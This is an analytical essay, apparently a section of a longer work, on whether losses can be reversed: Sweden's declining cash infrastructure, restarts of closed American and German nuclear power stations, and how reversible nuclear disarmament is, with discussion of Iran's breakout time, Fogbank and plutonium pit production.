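The network that supplies and collects cash is in a worse state than shops' acceptance of it. A shop that takes cash needs a supply of change and somewhere to deposit the day's takings. Between 2017 and 2024, the number of bank counters where businesses could deposit cash fell by about 85%. Loomis, a security company, is now practically the only supplier of change and the only commercial firm that collects takings, and it has no legal duty to continue. If it withdrew, the fixed cost c would rise for thousands of shops at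 once. An increase from 30,000 to 45,000 kronor would raise the threshold in the example from 375,000 to 562,500.

The accompanying changes to the payment services law therefore matter at least as much as the duty on shops. Since 2021, the six largest banks have had to make sure that people can withdraw cash and businesses can deposit it throughout the country. No more than 1.22% of the population may live over 25 kilometres by road from the nearest place to deposit cash. The new rules extend the duty to deposits by consumers. A bank that does not correct inadequate coverage when ordered to is fined 5,000 kronor for each person without adequate access, adjusted for the bank's size. For a bank of average size, a shortfall of 4,000 people could cost 20 million kronor.

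This duty has already had some effect. In July 2025 the Swedish Post and Telecom Authority found too few places for businesses to deposit their takings and referred the matter to the financial regulator, which closed the case after the shortfall was fixed. The banks' new duty to provide suitable services for change and takings would matter most if Loomis left, but it carries no fine. The banks' association expected its members to need until 2027 to comply, even with Loomis still operating. The Riksbank called the bill an important step in its *Payments Report 2026* (2026) but wanted further measures.

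Swedes have not gone back to paying in cash, and the law is unlikely to change that. Yet a 2024 survey for Bankomat, which runs many of Sweden's cash machines, found that 83% of people wanted to keep cash as an option. A person can want cash to be available in an emergency and still find a card quicker every day, but shops and banks can't cover their costs from customers who want cash available and rarely use it.

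Hedman argued in 2018 that people could do nothing to reverse the move away from cash, and on this point his pessimism has held up. Laurent (2023), in *Sweden is ditching cash. Just wait for the fallout*, quotes him as saying that convenience is "damn hard to legislate against". Swedes look very unlikely to return to paying for 40% of purchases in cash over the next ten years under any measures the government would accept. But calling the whole development irreversible obscures the fact that keeping cash usable for food and medicine is a much smaller task.

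### What the model could not foresee

The new law counts against Hedman's claim that nothing could be done. It does not explain why the forecast was wrong, because it came more than three years after the forecast date. In March 2023 shops were still free to refuse cash, and most chose to accept it.

The model compares the costs and profits of a shop that is free to refuse cash. The researchers knew that this freedom depended on Swedish contract law, but they treated the law as fixed. Hedman called the legal framework one of the key reasons for the country's lead. Better data on margins and the cost of safes would have improved the estimate of the threshold, but could not have shown whether parliament would let shops refuse cash once they reached it.

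The decline of cash made a change in the law more likely. Hedman complained in 2018 that no Swedish politician talked about the subject. By January 2021 the largest banks were legally required to provide cash services, and three years later the ministry ordered its inquiry because so few people were using cash. A forecast that only extends a trend leaves out the opposition that can form and slow the trend when it harms enough people.

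The researchers could have made their forecast conditional on shops remaining free to refuse cash, and estimated the chance of that separately. Suppose they had given a 0.7 chance that the law would stay the same, and a 0.6 chance that, if it did, most shops would refuse cash by some later year. The chance of both would be 0.42, so the forecast would have changed from likely to unlikely. Estimating whether the law would stay the same would have required political evidence, some of which was already available. Their 2017 paper mentions Kontantupproret, the "cash rebellion", a campaign demanding that banks accept cash again.

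## Closed nuclear power stations: which ones can be restarted?

Restarting a closed nuclear power station takes years of work and a great deal of money. No American station has returned to service after its owner shut it for dismantling, though owners are now trying to restart three. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Engineers say that several German stations could be restarted, but their owners refuse, and the chancellor has called the decision to close them irreversible.

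### What a restart needs, and what goes first

A restart needs a sound reactor and cooling systems, a licence to run them, trained staff, fuel, an owner who wants to sell the electricity and a government that permits it. A station still has some of these when it closes.

A nuclear station usually loses its owner's interest or the government's consent before it loses anything else it needs for a restart, because losing one of them is normally why it closes. At the Duane Arnold station in Iowa, the utility that bought the power chose not to renew its contract, so the owner planned to shut the station. Iowa Public Radio's *What restarting the Duane Arnold power plant tells us about nuclear energy* (2026) reports that a violent storm in August 2020 damaged two sets of cooling towers and brought the closure forward. The German government withdrew its consent in 2011, after the Fukushima accident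 in Japan, and the country's last reactors stopped twelve years later.

A nuclear station loses its fuel and its right to operate within weeks of closing. The Palisades station in Michigan closed in May 2022. Its licence passed that month to a company that planned to dismantle it, and workers had removed the fuel from the reactor by the end of June. Staff leave over a longer period. The Duane Arnold station kept a few dozen employees, but hundreds lost their jobs and most of them left the area, according to Iowa Public Radio's *U.S. Department of Energy loans $1.9 billion to help restart Duane Arnold* (2026).

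The reactor and its cooling systems are usually the last things a closed station loses. They deteriorate while idle, but often slowly enough for an owner to repair them. The loss becomes practically irreversible when workers cut them up, which may be many years after closure.

The things a closed station loses first are often the easiest to replace. Palisades got new fuel from a manufacturer that had supplied it for decades, according to WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026). Training new operators takes longer, though former employees may come back. But replacing a reactor vessel and its main pipes would come close to building a new station. A station with no fuel, no operating licence and hardly any staff can therefore look beyond recovery even though its vessel and main pipes are still intact.

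### Palisades since 2022

Palisades has a single 805-megawatt reactor, which began commercial operation in 1971 and is now licensed until 2031. After the closure, its owner, Entergy, transferred it to Holtec International for dismantling. Holtec did only limited work before announcing that it wanted to restart the station, and it began seeking the necessary approvals in late 2023. The Biden and Trump administrations both backed the plan, and the Department of Energy offered up to $1.52 billion in loan guarantees, according to WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026). Free Times' *Palisades Nuclear Plant Begins Fuel Loading as Holtec Pursues Historic Restart* (2026) puts the state's contribution at $300 million.

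Inspections then found cracks in about 1,400 tubes of the steam generators, which use hot water from the reactor to make steam for the turbine. Holtec repaired the tubes, replaced fittings in the reactor's lid, chemically cleaned the cooling circuit, overhauled the turbine and retrained the operators. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters final stage of work before restart* (2026) reported in July that the major projects were complete but more than 5,000 smaller jobs remained.

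Workers began loading fuel at Palisades on 31 August 2026. They soon had to stop because one fuel assembly (a bundle of fuel rods) tipped 30 degrees after they put it in place. Holtec told regulators that its normal machine could not retrieve the assembly, and had a special one built. Nearby residents called the method untested and unsafe, but regulators approved it, and workers removed the assembly in October, according to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026).

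By 30 November all 204 assemblies were in the reactor, the lid was back on and the station was in "cold shutdown", with its cooling water at atmospheric pressure and below 93°C. According to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026), Holtec still has to test the control and safety systems, heat and pressurise the water, start the chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid. A month earlier the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, had said the station might restart by the end of November. Holtec no longer gives a date, but a contract commits it to selling power by 1 March 2027.

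Holtec originally planned to generate electricity in the autumn of 2025, about two years after it began the licensing process. The project has now taken three years, an overrun of at least half, even though nobody had dismantled the reactor. An estimate of the time needed to restart a partly dismantled station should allow for a similar overrun, plus the time needed to replace the missing parts.

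A successful restart could still be a poor investment. Kevin Kamps of the campaign group Don't Waste Michigan calls Palisades a "zombie reactor" that wastes billions in public money. Whether the restart is worth the money depends largely on how long the reactor runs. Suppose the restart costs $1.8 billion, roughly the sum of the federal guarantees and the state money, and the reactor produces 90% of its maximum output. If it closes when its licence expires in 2031, the restart will have cost about $72 per megawatt-hour generated, before interest, fuel and wages. If regulators extend the licence to 2051, as Holtec intends to request, the figure falls to about $12.

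### Three Mile Island and Duane Arnold

Constellation closed its Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor in Pennsylvania in September 2019. (Unit 2, next to it, had a partial meltdown in 1979.) In September 2024 Constellation announced that it would restart the 835-megawatt reactor as the Crane Clean Energy Center and sell the power to Microsoft for 20 years. It has a $1 billion federal loan and has asked the regulator for an exemption and three licence amendments so that it can run the reactor until 2034, when the old licence would have expired. The company says the work is ahead of schedule for a return in 2027 (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). Constellation also arranged to transfer rights to feed 760 megawatts into the grid from another of its stations, so a restart probably also requires securing such rights.

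Duane Arnold is the least advanced of the three. Its owner, NextEra Energy, announced in October 2025 that it would bring the 615-megawatt station back by early 2029 and sell power to Google under a 25-year contract. World Nuclear News' *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart* (2026) reports a federal loan of up to $1.9 billion. The federal regulator plans to issue its licensing decisions by January 2028.

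The owners of Crane and Duane Arnold each announced a restart about five years after closure and allowed roughly three more years to produce power. The stations stayed recoverable during those five years because their owners left the reactors largely alone, whether or not they expected to need them again. Until one of the three stations produces electricity, the planned restarts are evidence only that experienced companies and lenders believe restarts can work.

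### The German dispute

German law has ruled out restarting closed reactors since 2011. Eight reactors closed that year, and three of the remaining reactors (Brokdorf, Grohnde and Gundremmingen C) closed in December 2021. The last three, Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2, were due to close by the end of 2022, but the government let them run until April 2023 because energy prices had surged after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

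In March 2025 the industry association Kerntechnik Deutschland (KernD) claimed that up to six closed reactors could technically be restarted. It estimated that restarting each one would cost €1–3 billion, depending on how far dismantling had gone, and that the work would take three to five years, according to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear association calls for restart of reactors*. In its statement *Achieve the 2045 climate targets with the restart of nuclear power!* (2025), KernD called for an immediate halt to dismantling and warned that delay would raise the cost. KernD's members include Framatome, which built the German stations, and the fuel company Urenco. They know the technology well but would also earn money from a restart.

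A group of former power station managers, including former heads of Emsland and Philippsburg, made a similar case in a June 2026 letter to Chancellor Friedrich Merz and two other leading politicians. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* quotes them as saying that the recently closed stations can return "from a purely technical point of view". They argued that Germany still had the necessary expertise, because stations of German or similar design are running or under construction in countries such as Spain, Switzerland and Brazil. They asked the government to suspend dismantling and change the Atomic Energy Act.

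The managers relied on a report by the Radiant Energy Group, a pro-nuclear think tank, and the campaign group Nuklearia. It concluded that up to 14 reactors could be restarted if dismantling stopped and preparations began in January 2027. Five of them could be running again about four years later, according to a Bild article summarised by the Czech news site Parlamentní listy in *Německá chyba, kterou nelze opravit*. The same article gives a cost of €37 per megawatt-hour, compared with a wholesale price of around €90.

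KernD counted six restartable reactors in 2025 and Radiant counted 14 a year later, although no reactor's condition had improved in between. The higher figure seems to include stations that need much more rebuilding. The nuclear critic Mycle Schneider objects that recommissioning old, contaminated reactors would practically amount to commissioning new ones, because they would have to meet so many modern requirements. Both sides could be right about different stations. Any count of restartable reactors should therefore include how much of each one the owner would have to replace.

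### What the owners say

The companies that own Germany's last three reactors do not want to restart them. Markus Krebber, the chief executive of RWE, which owns Emsland, told analysts in November 2024 that "we have passed that point in Germany", comparing it with countries that can extend the life of a working reactor. He said restarting a closed reactor was "not impossible" and was politically feasible "if somebody wants it", but unlikely given the obstacles and the economics.

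S&P Global's *German utilities say no way back for nuclear power despite market hype* (2024) reports that Krebber thought a restart would need federal and state permits, regulatory approval, help with training staff and a long-term contract to sell the power. The contract mattered because the work would take three or four years, so the reactors would start up under the next government, which might close them again. The next day, Nadia Jakobi, finance chief of E.ON, whose subsidiary PreussenElektra operated Isar 2, said there was no economically sensible way to bring the stations back, even if it were technically possible.

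In February 2025 EnBW, the owner of Neckarwestheim 2, said that reversing its dismantling would take many years and enormous investment. E.ON called a restart "primarily a political question". All three companies pointed to serious obstacles, but none claimed that a restart was physically impossible, and KernD and the former managers deny that it is. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a restart would be profitable and who would bear the risk that politicians change their minds again. Radiant's €37 figure does not settle this disagreement, because even a reactor that produces cheap electricity is a bad investment if a government closes it after four years.

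The owners know the condition of their reactors best, so their estimates of the work a restart would take deserve weight. But they are also legally required to dismantle the reactors and don't want to reopen a political fight, so they have little reason to look for a cheap way to restart them.

### Merz and "irreversible"

Before the election of February 2025, Merz's Christian Democrats (CDU) promised to examine whether the closed reactors could be restarted. The day after winning, Merz said that they were "not like a desk lamp that you can turn on and off" and would not be restarted during the coming term. But he also called a moratorium on dismantling "necessary" to keep the option open, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's former reactor operators lukewarm on Merz's nuclear "dismantling moratorium" idea*. His coalition partner, the Social Democrats (SPD), rejected a return to nuclear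 power, and the coalition agreement did not include one.

On 10 March 2026, Merz said he agreed with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who had called the move away from nuclear power a "strategic mistake". But he said earlier governments had decided on the phase-out and "the decision is irreversible". Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany's nuclear phaseout 'irreversible' but experts disagree* quotes a Nuklearia spokesman, who said some of the stations could be repaired, and the nuclear expert Rainer Klute, who said, "This decommissioning is not irreversible."

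Merz was calling a decision irreversible, while Klute was talking about machinery. Taken literally, Merz was wrong, because parliament can repeal a law. Thurau (2026) explains in *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* that Merz could find a majority for a return only with votes from the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), and he has ruled out working with it. By "irreversible", he therefore meant that the decision will not change given his choice of allies.

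The dispute has continued. In July 2026 an opinion piece in the magazine Cicero accused the SPD-run environment ministry of trying to prevent a return to nuclear power. In November Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) reported that an expert council of the think tank R21 wanted a larger role for nuclear power. Neither changed the law or the owners' position.

### How much of the stations is left?

All the German reactors are at some stage of dismantling, but companies usually say publicly only that the work is under way. EnBW has obtained and used dismantling licences for all five of its reactors, including Neckarwestheim 2. RWE blew up the two 160-metre cooling towers at Gundremmingen in October 2025, and the towers at Philippsburg are also gone. Radiant's first five candidates are Brokdorf, Emsland, Grohnde, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2, which are all the reactors that closed in 2021 or 2023 except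 Gundremmingen C.

The demolition of a cooling tower is weak evidence that a station cannot be restarted. Duane Arnold lost the use of cooling towers in 2020, and its owner still expects to restart it. Cuts into the reactor vessel, the steam generators or the main cooling pipes are stronger evidence. A statement that dismantling is "ongoing" does not show whether workers have cut into these parts, since a company may begin with pumps and cables that it could replace.

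### Physical, legal and political barriers

The two countries differ on nearly every requirement except fuel.

| Requirement | The three American stations | The most recently closed German stations | Main barrier in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor and cooling systems | Largely intact, with repairs needed | Partly dismantled, to an extent that varies by station | Physical, and growing |
| Licence | Owners seek changes to licences that had years left to run | The law bans operation and requires dismantling | Legal |
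| Staff | Owners retrain or hire | Owners would need help with training, though some expertise survives | Time and money |
| Fuel | Palisades has loaded its fuel | Urenco says supply would be easy | None of importance |
| Willing owner | Yes, with long contracts and federal loans or guarantees | No | Will |
| Political consent | Two presidents of different parties gave support | The SPD refuses, and Merz won't use AfD votes | Will |

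The legal barrier also depends on political will, because parliament could remove it. The owners' refusal does too, at least in part, because a government could offer them a guaranteed price and compensation for an early closure, or let other investors take over the stations. The American owners restarted their reactors partly because they had buyers for their power and cheap public credit, and German owners have been offered neither.

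In Germany, political will currently limits the chance of a restart more than physical damage does. Suppose, as a guess, that there is a 5% chance that a government orders a restart in time for power by 2035, and a 40% chance that the attempt succeeds. The chance of a restart is then 2%. It would rise only to 5% if every reactor were in perfect condition and success were certain, but to 40% if the government were certain to try. The conclusion holds for other numbers as long as a government is much less likely to order a restart than the attempt is to succeed. It will weaken as dismantling lowers the chance of success.

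### Can anyone date the threshold?

The date when a closure becomes practically irreversible depends on who would restart the reactors and when the power would be needed. RWE could not legally restart Emsland on its own after the plant closed in April 2023. The chance that the present coalition would restart the reactors fell close to zero in 2025, when the CDU accepted the SPD's refusal. The German state could still change course after a later election.

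Radiant's figures give the state a rough deadline. They imply that work begun in January 2027 would deliver the first power in January 2031. If each year of delay adds six months to the job, as in the shipyard example, then work begun *s* years after January 2027 would start the first reactor in 2031 + 1.5*s*. Assuming Germany wants the power by January 2035, work has to begin within about 2.7 years of January 2027, by late summer 2029.

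The next regular election is due in early 2029. A new government would have only about half a year to form a coalition, change the law and find an owner. If the work overran by half, as at Palisades, it would take six years instead of four and would have to begin by spring 2028, before the election. On this slower estimate, a restart in time for 2035 is probably already out of reach unless the present coalition breaks up or changes its mind, but work could start as late as 2031 and still provide power by 2040.

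Dismantling adds to the time needed for a restart unevenly, not by a steady six months a year. Removing replaceable equipment may add almost nothing, while cutting up a reactor vessel may add years. Each station therefore has its own physical threshold, which an outsider could forecast from the owner's dismantling schedule, so closed reactors are unusually easy to monitor if their owners publish what they plan to remove and when.

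### Does calling a loss irreversible make it so?

Merz's critics could argue that his statement is self-fulfilling. If the chancellor says that nuclear power cannot return, nobody has a reason to stop the dismantling, young engineers choose other careers, and in a few years the reactors will be beyond repair.

The timing only partly supports this argument. German law already required owners to begin dismantling "immediately" after closure, and RWE had demolished the Gundremmingen towers five months before Merz spoke. If he had instead said that a return was possible but his coalition would not attempt it, the dismantling would have continued in the same way. The law and the SPD's refusal explain the dismantling much better than the word does. The word also didn't end the debate, since the former managers wrote their letter to him less than four months later.

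American experience also counts against a strong version of the claim. Pennsylvania's government describes Three Mile Island Unit 1 as having been "permanently shut down" in 2019, and Holtec International's *Holtec Announces Start of Fuel Loading at Palisades Nuclear Power Plant* (2026) calls Palisades "permanently shuttered". The owners pursued restarts anyway once somebody offered to buy the power. Nobody had dismantled the reactors while they were closed, so the label did no lasting damage. In Germany, the belief that the stations will never return removes the main argument against dismantling them, and the damage from dismantling lasts even if the belief changes.

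Merz gave up the moratorium he had called necessary a year earlier. Whether it would have been worth the cost depends on figures the owners could supply. Suppose that leaving one reactor vessel and its cooling circuit untouched until the end of 2029 costs €150 million, and that a restart would be worth €2 billion more than it cost. The pause would then be worth paying for if it raised the chance of a successful restart by more than 7.5 percentage points. A chance of only 2% would be too low to justify it, but someone who expects the next government to favour nuclear power could reasonably put the chance higher. Merz could have ruled out a restart by his coalition before 2029 and still let the owners leave the most important parts alone until then.

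## Nuclear weapons: measuring reversibility by the time to rebuild

Campaigners for German nuclear power want closed stations to stay recoverable, whereas nuclear disarmament is meant to be hard to reverse. A state that gives up its weapons has to convince others that it could not quickly rebuild them, and it wants the same assurance about its rivals. Negotiators have therefore had to ask how irreversible disarmament needs to be, and much of the answer depends on how long rebuilding would take.

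### From a principle to a scale

The principle of irreversibility comes from arms-control talks in the 1990s between the United States and first the Soviet Union, then Russia. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which commits its members to work in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, does not mention it. According to a working paper for the NPT Review Conference, the word first appeared in an agreed final document in 2000, when the members adopted 13 "practical steps" towards disarmament. The fifth step, a single sentence, applied "the principle of irreversibility" to disarmament and related arms control without defining it.

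In 2010 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty named irreversibility, transparency and verification as the three principles of disarmament. Irreversibility remained the least developed of the three, according to Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2024). That report covers one of three conferences that the British and Norwegian governments supported in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The British Foreign Office also paid for two years of research by the University of York, King's College London and VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to verify treaties.

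*Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011), an earlier VERTIC report, treated irreversibility as a matter of degree, because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon. It also separated irreversibility from verification. An inspector can confirm that a state has dismantled a weapon without learning how soon the state could build another.

Later studies mostly follow this approach. Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein conclude in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (2025) that full irreversibility is impossible, because a state can rebuild its programme if it has the time and resources and accepts the backlash. Under the working definition, willingness to face a backlash affects the chance that a state tries to rebuild, while time and resources affect the chance that it succeeds.

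Mayhew and colleagues examine measures ranging from disposing of weapons-usable material and ending investment in design laboratories to destroying every plant that could make such material. The most drastic would probably add the most time to rebuilding, but they are also the hardest to agree on because some plants have civilian uses. British Pugwash's *Pugwash Meeting on Irreversibility in the Nuclear Domain* suggests that resilience may be a more realistic aim than absolute irreversibility.

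Longer rebuilding times are not always safer, because the difference between rivals' times also matters. Suppose two rivals disarm, and each would need 12 months to rebuild. If one cheats and the other finds out at once, the cheater gains little lead. If one needs 24 months and the other 6, the average is longer, but the faster state could be armed for a year and a half before its rival caught up, so the slower state might reasonably refuse to sign the agreement.

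### Rebuilding time and warning time

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. It revealed the programme only afterwards, so inspectors had to check its account of work they had not observed. The fact that South Africa has not rearmed is mainly evidence that its governments have not wanted to. It doesn't show how long rebuilding would take, which would depend on how much material, equipment and expertise the country still had when it began.

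Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used a narrower measure called breakout time, which is the time a country would need to produce enough material for one weapon. It excludes the time needed to build the weapon, so a breakout estimate can be much shorter than an estimate of the time to a finished bomb, even when two analysts agree about everything else.

Both measures start on the day a government decides to go ahead, but other countries don't see that decision. They need to know their warning time, which is the rebuilding time minus the time they take to notice. Suppose a state needs 12 months to build a weapon. If inspectors would discover the attempt after 1 month, other countries have 11 months to respond. If there are no inspectors, and intelligence agencies notice only after 8 months, other countries have 4 months. To regain 11 months of warning without inspectors,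 they would have to lengthen the work to 19 months.

Inspection can therefore be as useful as demolition. It gives others a better chance to stop a state from building a weapon, and a government that expects to be caught is less likely to try, even though inspection doesn't reduce its ability to build one.

### Iran since June 2025

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign, destroying or badly damaging the three uranium-enrichment plants known to be operating. Before the strikes, US intelligence agencies had estimated that Iran could produce the material for a bomb and build it in about three to six months. Afterwards they raised the estimate to about nine months to a year, according to anonymous sources cited in The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say* (2026). By these estimates,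 the strikes added roughly six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb.

A second war began on 28 February 2026. The US mainly attacked conventional military targets, though Israel hit some nuclear ones, and in May US intelligence agencies still estimated that Iran would need up to a year to build a bomb. A White House spokeswoman said that the June 2025 operation had "obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities". Her claim is compatible with the agencies' estimate, because Iran could still be a year from a bomb even if every facility had been destroyed.

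Eric Brewer, who once led US intelligence assessments of the programme, gave The Straits Times the most likely reason. As far as anyone knows, Iran still has all its nuclear material, probably in underground sites that American bombs cannot reach. Before the strikes, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. If Iran still has this stock, it does not have to repeat the years of work that produced it.

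The estimate could be too short. Israel has killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, and David Albright, a former inspector, said their deaths had made it much less certain that Iran could build a bomb that worked as intended. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that Iran would find it harder to defend its sites during an attempt to build one, because American strikes had damaged its air defences.

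The estimated time to rebuild could also be too long. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning and they have never seen the plant. In a confidential report of November 2026, the agency told its members that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether the plant held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). If the plant survived in working order, Iran may have less to rebuild than analysts assume.

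Outside experts have given similar assessments since then. In August, specialists in ynet's *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (2026) ("Five months of war did not stop Iran's nuclear programme") thought that Iran could still produce a bomb in under a year. In *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026), the Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai says the strikes caused a significant delay but left Iran with the resources to rebuild. None of these people has been inside the bombed sites, and they may all depend on much the same information, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

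Iran has not let inspectors into those sites since the strikes. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the last quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained on 19 November that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" about the uranium, meaning it no longer had an unbroken record of how much there is and where. They said there was no technical obstacle to a visit.

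That record may be harder to restore than inspectors' access. If inspectors returned and found 400 kilograms, they would have to work out whether the bombs had buried the other 40.9 kilograms or someone had moved them. Each further month without inspections gives them more movements to reconstruct.

The strikes added about six months to the estimated time needed to build a bomb, but the loss of inspections may also have cancelled that gain. If other countries would now take more than six months longer to notice an attempt, they have less warning than before the bombing. Satellites and spies may keep the added delay shorter than that, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies can check.

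These estimates also don't cover whether Iran will try to build a weapon. Iran denies seeking nuclear weapons, and the IAEA and US intelligence agencies believe that it stopped developing a warhead in 2003, although Israel and some experts think it secretly continued parts of that work. An attack can make Iran more likely to try, even if it makes success less likely. To use invented numbers, if Iran has a 5% chance of trying and an 80% chance of succeeding if it tries, its overall chance of building a weapon is 4%. If bombing lowers the chance of success to 50% but raises the chance of an attempt to 15%, the overall chance rises to 7.5%.

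An agreement could reduce both factors, for example by moving the uranium abroad. But Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in November that Iran "will not remove a single atom" of it, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reports. Talks between Iran and the United States were still deadlocked on 1 December, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

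### Relearning to make Fogbank

The United States has struggled to rebuild capabilities it never meant to give up. One was the ability to make a classified material code-named Fogbank. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear warheads, needed Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in March 2009 that the National Nuclear Security Administration had last made the warhead material Fogbank in the 1980s and had kept few records of how it did so. By the time the agency needed more, almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* reports that work stopped while experts searched the old records, and that the military waited more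 than a year for its refurbished warheads.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that favours arms reductions, denied that the country had lost its nuclear expertise. It blamed bad management, quoting GAO's finding that the NNSA had mishandled one of the programme's highest risks, at a cost of $69 million. GAO's account supports both explanations. The NNSA had forgotten how to make the material, but it knew of this risk and had prepared a strategy for it. With better management, the same gap in knowledge would probably have cost less.

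The loss was also reversible in the end. The delay of about a year was a nuisance, but it would have been far more serious if the country had needed the warheads within months. About two decades without production had turned a routine job into a research project, and the NNSA apparently discovered how much knowledge it had lost only when it tried to restart production.

### The gap in pit production

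A larger gap opened in the production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. The United States stopped making them in quantity at the end of the 1980s. The NNSA now plans to make 80 a year, 30 at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023).

Under a 2014 law, Los Alamos had to produce at least 10 pits in fiscal year 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether the lab had met the requirement, an NNSA spokesman declined to answer, citing classification. In April 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a congressional committee that Los Alamos had "just begun" production. Salem (2026), in *EnergySec*, reports that Wright's goals were 100 pits during the current administration and 80 a year by 2030.

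The law also sets 2030 as the deadline for making 80 pits a year, but Defense Daily reported that by January 2023 the NNSA did not expect to reach that rate until about 2036. *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*, published later by the Arms Control Association, gives Savannah River a completion date of September 2035 and a cost of over $22 billion. If that date holds, Los Alamos would have to make all 80 pits itself in 2030, but it plans to make 30 and has had trouble buying equipment.

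Even the official dates rest on incomplete planning. In 2020 GAO recommended a full schedule for plutonium work, but the NNSA had not produced one by December 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026). The NNSA had also promised an estimate of the programme's total cost by September 2025, but in April 2026 GAO was still waiting for one that met its standards.

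Even with a working production line, the NNSA would need 25 years to replace 2,000 old pits at 80 a year, and about 67 years at 30 a year. Estimates of rebuilding time therefore need a stated endpoint, such as the first pit, production at the planned rate, or the last replacement.

The period from the 2014 law to 2036 is 22 years, even though the United States is rich, invented the technology and has ordered its return. The country could do it faster, but thousands of existing pits remain in service, so the programme has had to compete with others for money and attention. Still, this is the kind of attempt the government has actually made, and a forecaster who assumed wartime urgency would have been wrong by many years.

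The share of the delay that comes from lost skill is harder to estimate. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that cost overruns on the NNSA's major construction projects had grown from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion since 2023, and the projects' combined delays from 9 years to 30. It attributed these increases to management, suppliers and the price of inputs. Given this record, the NNSA might have been late with a new pit plant even if its experts had never left.

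### Can people "uninvent" a weapon?

Fogbank fits an argument that MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made 14 years before GAO's report. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* disputed the common belief that nuclear weapons can never be uninvented. It distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can. People mostly pass on tacit knowledge by working together. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses the same distinction to examine where newer nuclear states found their workforce.

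MacKenzie and Spinardi based their case on the history of weapons programmes and the recollections of designers. In an article for The Independent, they wrote that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

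If weapons design depends that much on tacit knowledge, the ability to do it can die out. Suppose every state stopped designing weapons and trained no new designers. Once the last experienced people had gone, a state that wanted the bomb again would have the documents but not the skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that its work would then have some of the characteristics of reinvention rather than simple copying. They call this uninvention only in a qualified sense. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) uses the term *unmaking* and counts the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex.

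Critics can reply that later builders should need less time than the first ones did, because they know that the weapon works and can draw on decades of published science and better industrial equipment. This is a good objection to the claim that lost skill would make weapons impossible to rebuild, but MacKenzie and Spinardi claim only that it would make rebuilding slower. Even a few extra years could matter a great deal to a government that wanted the weapon in a crisis.

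A lack of skill may also not be what holds a programme back. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis asks how essential tacit knowledge is and first lists many other needs, including nuclear material, money and institutions able to run a large project. In Iran's case, Brewer stresses the surviving uranium, while Albright stresses the deaths of scientists. Albright's remark that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed" is close to MacKenzie and Spinardi's view. But the American estimate did not change between the summer of 2025 and May 2026, which suggests that the agencies give more weight to the material.

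Another objection is that documents and computers can replace some of the skill. After the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons, its laboratories began to train new scientists with simulations. Gusterson (2005) describes these scientists trying to make sense of test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had long sat in filing cabinets. This partly supports the objection, since the newcomers could learn from old records and new computers. But the laboratories never closed, and even there, replacing one glue in an ageing weapon could alarm designers who weren't sure the weapon would still work.

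Fogbank does not show how much the loss of experts mattered by itself, because the NNSA also had few records. A fairer test would give newcomers complete records but no veterans to ask. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is strongest for work that depends on practice and was poorly documented, and weaker for calculations that a computer can repeat.

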